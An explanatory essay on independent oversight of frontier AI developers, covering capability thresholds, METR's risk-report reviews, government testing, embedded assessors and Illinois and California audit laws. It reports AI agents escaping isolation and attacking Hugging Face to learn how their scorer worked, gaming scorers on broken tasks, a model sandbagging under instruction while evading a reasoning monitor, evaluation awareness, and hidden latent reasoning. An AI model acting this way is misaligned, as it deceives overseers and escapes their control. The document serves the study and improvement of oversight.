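The inference is sound when it goes from a stronger model to a weaker one. If Opus 5.5 cannot replace a rare expert, a weaker model with the same training and tools probably cannot either. Anthropic (2026) used this reasoning in its Transparency Hub for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, although Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA. The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is riskier because Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many general evaluations, and a small gain could matter if Mythos 5.1 was already close to the threshold. Zvi made a similar point in *Claude Opus 5*, where he accepted the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, provided that Opus 5 being cheaper and faster did not change the answer.

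The threshold's wording also changed during the year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks company policies, describes the older version as covering models that help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The new version requires a model to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly accelerated a team of experts without replacing any of them could meet the old description but not the new one. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, which seems closer to the old wording than to the new, but still placed the model below CB-2.

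Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design among the outside testers that examined the model before release. The system card's executive summary cites outside tests in support of its finding on AI research, but none in support of its finding on CB-2. MCNAIR published an independent assessment of the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, using only public evidence. MCNAIR noted how much that finding depended on evaluations that need many people to run, and knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May. A review of public evidence can identify weak support for a claim, but it cannot recover what experts observed when they worked with the model, and a judgement about replacing an expert would have to rest on those observations.

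### Why a finding of "not crossed" needs more scrutiny

A developer loses money and time when a model is found to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In its standard form, Astra completed 2.4% of defensive tasks that required confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for approved users. A finding that the model has not crossed the threshold spares the developer these losses, so the developer has a reason to accept weak evidence for it.

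A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence should be. Suppose that safeguards would cost C and prevent the harm completely, that a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of L, and that q is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards are worth their cost when

q > C / L

If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worthwhile even at a probability of 0.1%. But if a developer would pay for all the safeguards and suffer only a twentieth of the loss, because most of the harm would fall on other people, its break-even probability is 2%. If it considered only its own interests, it would leave out safeguards that society needs whenever the probability was between 0.1% and 2%. In this example, a finding of "not crossed" requires more than 99.9% confidence, which few of the tests described so far could support.

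The measurements can also err in the developer's favour without anyone intending it. Poor elicitation and refusals lower scores, and OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra could do. A model might also underperform deliberately. Contamination and cheating can instead raise scores.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance. When it told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, and nobody has shown that it deliberately underperforms in real evaluations. Even so, the result makes every reassuring score the model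 received less reliable, because the usual check for deception no longer works well.

The two claims that kept Astra out of stricter categories had less outside support than the claim that it was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI placed it below High for AI self-improvement based on five tests that the company ran itself. On one, finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, Astra scored 78%, which was below the indicative threshold. For biology, OpenAI placed it below Critical because it did not reach the indicative score on any of four tests. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI set provisional thresholds for them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. SecureBio tested Astra separately and found record scores on two virology tests but no clear improvement on two others. A reviewer would want to know how much the experts' answers varied, because the closest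 result, 0.53, was not far below its threshold of 0.60.

A developer can also be wrong when it concludes that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Unnecessary restrictions keep useful tools from biologists and security teams, and a developer may gain prestige from announcing that its model is too powerful for ordinary release. These are reasons to review such findings as well. But people who lose access will complain and can show what they have lost, whereas nobody outside the company is likely to notice that it missed a threshold crossing until the model causes harm.

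### The case for precaution instead of review

A developer can avoid much of this problem by applying safeguards before it is sure it needs them. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, three weeks before it confirmed the classification. No category is stricter than Critical, so an outside review of the classification would then have done little except cause delay.

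Anthropic has also acted cautiously. It found that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, but still released it with the expanded biological safeguards that it uses for Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.1. These safeguards reduce the harm if the finding is wrong. gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements bias developers towards concluding that a threshold was "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would make caution the default.

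This argument is right that when a developer has treated a model as dangerous, reviewers do more good by examining the safeguards first than by disputing the label. But the classification still matters, because developers can loosen the safeguards later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to restrict fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have helped researchers, but Anthropic also accepted more risk by making it, and the evidence for that decision matters as much as the evidence for the original safeguards.

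A developer can also take fewer precautions with some of its models than with others. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 narrower biological safeguards than Opus 5.5 because it judged those two models less able to help develop new weapons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds for its models. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), it publishes regular Risk Reports that assess its whole range of models, and a system card for each new one, according to hugobowne in *Section 2*. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the policy's basic design principle. A flexible policy gives more weight to the company's reasoning, so independent reviewers have to examine that reasoning as well as the test scores.

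METR had begun doing this before the change. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, so METR could see what the public version left out.

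METR (2026) had similar access when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised 3 March draft separately, and documented how the two reviews differed. The second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but recommended more analysis in places.

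A sharper disagreement followed in May over the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, before it automated research completely.

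METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden METR's doubts about that evidence, and Anthropic could have reused a weak survey method for a later model for which the conclusion was no longer true. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

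METR published its review about three months after Opus 4.6 was released, drawing on evidence that had emerged in the meantime. This was too late to affect that release, though the review could still improve the next report. In its later review of Anthropic's July models, METR again agreed about the risk but questioned the classification.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy now requires external review of Risk Reports under certain conditions, according to Kim's *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul* (2026). The requirement applies to these periodic reports and not to the system cards in which Anthropic classifies new models. Anthropic published its finding that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 in a system card. The companies set the conditions for outside review themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to how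 the company governs and reviews these reports, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a rewrite of OpenAI's safety framework that was under way that month.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers who cannot see the unpublished evidence judge whether the published part is enough to support those conclusions.

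### Government testing before release

Government institutes can test models without depending on developers for income. The UK AISI is a research body within a government department, not a regulator, so it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May, Hatheway (2026) reported in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI also worked through voluntary agreements and had just added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI.

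Under a voluntary agreement, the developer controls how much an institute can see and for how long. UK AISI could read Astra's raw written reasoning, which ordinary users cannot, and used this access to study whether monitors could still detect misbehaviour. It estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination may have inflated the estimate. But if it is roughly right, Astra can do much more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

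UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not have time to test whether the model could do so as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. It also found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning provided to ordinary users were missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. These gaps could weaken outside monitoring that relies on the summaries.

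Private testers faced tighter limits. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra, while the European Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most outside tests. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of those three days. The model's output referred to a possible evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another. Given that awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

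Neither institute could have used a finding to stop a release under these agreements. In May, the White House was considering a federal review of new models, but Hatheway noted that an unfavourable result would not necessarily have blocked a release, and argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubted CAISI's independence, because it described itself as industry's main point of contact in government. The published tests have still been useful. UK AISI's simulation found a weakness that OpenAI's own test had missed, and its work on monitoring gave other developers reason to look for the same change in their models. OpenAI included both sets of findings in the system card it published the day it released Astra.

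## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Embedded assessors work inside an AI developer so that they can examine how it trained a model and what copies of the model have already done on the company's own computers. A tester who gets the finished model for a few days cannot see either. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, and they announced their first agreements that autumn. Each company chose its assessors and negotiated the terms with them, so the value of these reviews depends heavily on what the contracts allow.

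### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them apply their own methods. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed someone to examine an incident instead of a model. On 29 July it agreed to admit two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

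*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. When they reported gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit OpenAI had added 1,196 more, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators had also misread "PHASEONE" in the messages as a phase of some joint project, and learned only on the third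 visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI supplied all the data, so the investigators checked for omissions by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support that figure, because if they had traced all 100 messages, the 3/n rule would limit the missing share to about 3%.

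Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as agents that had used the message board. The investigators therefore relied on an OpenAI product that was itself under investigation, although they were independent of OpenAI's staff.

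METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

The agreement limited them to seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own inquiry, and events after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a separate 37-page account covering a longer period. Wijk and colleagues did not see that account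 before publication and did not check its claims.

They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation yet, but it concerns a question that the July agreement had excluded.

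### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of progress and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and promised outsiders "employee-like access".

Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary. Its layers of control include a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

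The pledge and the accord set different standards. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its safety controls, which an assessor could do using material the company selected. The employee-like access that Altman pledged would let an assessor look for material the company had not thought to offer. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the accord but not the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes the omission and takes it as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

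### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | Subject | Limits and audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and data; approved staff contacts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
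| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |

OpenAI selected a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within that run, METR may set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed.

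Depending on the task, assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints let an assessor see when an unwanted behavior appeared and what the model was learning then. Someone who tests only the finished model can observe the behavior but would struggle to trace its cause.

OpenAI also has a say in who does the work and whom they meet. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If another employee approaches them, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. A company has good reason to know who is giving secrets to outsiders, but an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored may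 not want those managers to know about the conversation.

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the Hugging Face investigation, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The investigators could report this because OpenAI had disclosed it itself. Otherwise, an assessor bound by Apollo's terms would have needed to find the message boards in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the researchers' account before reporting it.

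This rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken about projects they know second-hand, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though they might not know whether it was trivial or alarming.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms improve on METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some conclusions. OpenAI and Apollo could still disagree about what to remove, because details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of a danger.

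Money affects the four organisations differently. METR, which takes no fees for its evaluations, announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as evidence of good motives. He may be right, but OpenAI could try to buy Goodfire again, and that possibility could discourage Goodfire's managers from criticising it. Disclosing takeover approaches lets readers weigh the conflict of interest. A cooling-off period, during which an assessor may not join or sell itself to the company it reviewed, would reduce the incentive to be lenient.

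### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment shows what embedded work can add. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine these claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model did attempt it, someone could detect the reasoning behind the attempt.

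Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

To examine the training claim, Apollo needs to know which behaviour OpenAI rewarded. In the Hugging Face runs, many of the agents on the message board were given broken tasks with no legitimate solution, and they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. If training included similar tasks and sometimes rewarded cheating, the model could have learned to cheat. Apollo will have training data and records of OpenAI's interventions during training, which could show whether this happened.

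The claim about tests most resembles Apollo's earlier work. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were inconclusive. Over four months, the team can build more realistic tests and compare behaviour in them with records of ordinary use.

Those records bear on the claim about internal use, which is hard to prove because a single attempt would refute it. Suppose that models attempt subversion in a share p of sessions, that Apollo examines n sessions chosen at random, and that it recognises an attempt with probability d. The highest rate consistent with a clean result then rises from 3/n to:

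p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If Apollo examined 10,000 sessions and could recognise every attempt to undermine safeguards, finding none would still not rule out a rate of 0.03%, or 300 attempts in a million sessions. If it could recognise only 11% of attempts, roughly the share of Astra's deliberate wrong answers that OpenAI's monitor caught, the same result would not rule out about 2,700 attempts in a million. Giving wrong answers is a different behaviour from undermining safeguards, so the second figure is only illustrative. Even so, Apollo cannot be confident that models have behaved well in internal use unless it is confident that it could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

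The calculation assumes a random sample. OpenAI has promised to show Apollo the behaviour its monitors flagged, but Apollo can learn little from flagged cases about what the monitors missed. Apollo would need to sample unflagged sessions as well, or do a check like the one the Hugging Face investigators did with their 100 messages.

### Critics, OpenAI's reply and three dismissals

Many AI safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Official documents show what a company decided, but messages may also show who disagreed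 and which problems staff found before writing a report. Assessors can learn some of this from interviews, but only if they know whom to ask.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, stressed that assessors already receive deep access to some of the company's most sensitive models and tools.

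That is a reasonable defence of a first phase. Access to checkpoints and training data goes well beyond what most pre-release testers get, and OpenAI could learn from a pilot before giving outsiders free access to its systems. But OpenAI had examples to follow even without a formal standard. METR had published proposals in October that included private interviews with staff and timely publication, and Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month before OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment of its training run would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

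OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not just hired for a specific job. He thought OpenAI's announcement showed that it wanted to quietly walk back Altman's promise.

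Boise State Public Radio does not report OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the employees' later criticism does not show that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on assessors. OpenAI's published answer is about the programme, which it describes as an early stage of a relationship it intends to deepen. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals removed someone who knew how outsiders had obtained and interpreted OpenAI's data, and they could make other employees more cautious about speaking openly to an assessor.

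### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Apollo, by contrast, has an approved list, and its contact at OpenAI is limited unless OpenAI permits it.

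METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with its competitors, so METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

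*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks that led to these terms. The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

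Even narrow redaction rights can lead to extensive cuts, as they did in METR's October study of research at Anthropic. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly helps, because it can at least warn readers when too much of the evidence for a published conclusion has been removed.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An error in that chapter could lead to many deaths, yet its reviewer has the weakest right to publish. A right to redact dangerous biological details would let Anthropic keep them out of print without controlling the review's conclusions.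 Anthropic says it will consider broader rights for SecureBio after this review.

Another partner, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards together. Faculty may test models expertly, but Anthropic would have to explain how a business whose owner is such a large partner meets these criteria.

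Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a comparison it acknowledges is imperfect. The most important difference is authority. A bank does not choose its examiners, who work for an agency that can act on what they find, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. They can still investigate some questions well, provided they choose those questions themselves and state which parts of the company they did not reach.

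### Which decisions an assessor can delay

The powers OpenAI and Anthropic have described for embedded assessors are limited to seeing and publishing information. The developer still decides whether to continue a training run, use a model internally or release it.

Releases also come too quickly for most of these assessments. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model's cyber abilities, whereas Apollo's work will last four months. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. An assessor already inside the company can work faster than a reviewer who starts from a finished report, but only if the company shares its evidence before it decides.

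Embedded assessors may have more influence over decisions that never become public. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, when most outside testers have not yet seen them. If METR found serious misbehaviour partway through a training run, OpenAI could stop the run and investigate, but it would also be free to continue. A pause is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack.

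The assessments can most directly limit what a developer says about its models. If Apollo had published evidence that OpenAI's models had attempted subversion in internal use, OpenAI would find it hard to keep telling the public that they never had. Even an inconclusive report would make that statement harder to defend.

A developer could give assessors more power by contract. For example, OpenAI could agree not to start a larger reinforcement learning run until METR had reported on the current one, with a deadline so that METR could not delay the larger run indefinitely. The developer could still decline to renew the contract, which is one argument for a legal requirement, such as a California proposal to require embedded verifiers.

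## Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to use one. Its government now wants to go further. In both states, the rules start with what developers tell the public about safety.

### Safety claims and the California lawsuit

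California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and preventing catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) describes these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none.

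SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they have followed their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer relies on a test with poor elicitation to announce that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. The announcement may be false, but it does not violate the prohibition if the developer reasonably trusted the test. The prohibition therefore deters lying more than overconfidence, while a reviewer who examined the test could catch either.

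A dispute over the law began within weeks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework called for extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such models. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. To settle the dispute, someone would have to interpret the framework and then examine the evidence about the model's autonomy, but SB 53 does not give anyone outside the company that job before a release.

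The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case on 16 November, under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests experimental models. According to the complaint, the company claimed to run these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

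No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own reporting and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

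Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. Either way, the state is seeking the evidence months after the public heard the assurances. An auditor with a right to the monitoring records could have checked those assurances against them earlier. The audit would have needed to cover internal testing, because the attack came from experimental models OpenAI was still evaluating.

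### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly modelled SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, largely on the Californian and New York laws and added the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

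Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, need an audit. Revenue reasonably indicates who can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A young company could train a model as capable as a larger developer's and avoid the audit until its revenue passed the threshold.

From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and commission an annual audit. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

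Audits therefore follow a schedule, regardless of what the developer is deciding at the time. If a developer releases a model at a random point between annual audits, customers will on average have used it for six months when the next audit begins. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so an annual auditor might examine Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had already replaced it.

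Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists, which may be the quickest way to increase the supply of auditors. Accountants have detailed standards for checking a company's books, but there is no agreed equivalent for judging whether a test of a model's hacking ability was good enough.

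The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but it may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Faculty, the Anthropic evaluator owned by Accenture, would be a hard case. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and it does not stop them from hiring an auditor's staff soon after an audit.

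Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could make re-analysis impractical. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to read their transcripts, which an auditor working by hand on the developer's premises could not have done.

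Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to dispute a redaction publicly, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

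The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and negligible for the largest. The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its turnover. If delaying a release would lose a developer more than $3 million, the Illinois penalty gives it little financial reason to delay, though it may still fear the publicity.

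### Does the auditor have to examine the evaluation evidence?

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which means Section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the audit's scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act's obligations.

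In the report, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit method and the information reviewed. The Act does not require the auditor to say whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer's tests could have detected the danger. The auditor has to examine evaluation evidence only as far as necessary to establish that the developer did what it promised.

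Two provisions support a more demanding interpretation. Section 10 contains the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with that section might need to compare a published summary with the raw results. The Act also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". It would be odd to require a federal audit to cover that assessment if the state's own audit did not.

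These are good arguments for looking deeper, but they probably do not create a duty to do so. The detailed list of what an audit report must contain does not include an opinion on the quality of the risk assessment. The ban on misleading statements also exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Under the Act, a conscientious auditor could re-analyse the test results, but a cheaper one could probably examine only procedures.

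How much an auditor can check also depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the developer commits to running a version of the model without safeguards 100 times on each task, the auditor can ask for the records of all 100 attempts, but if it commits only to "appropriate testing", the auditor has almost nothing to measure its conduct against. The Act gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, because they can face a penalty for departing from their frameworks.

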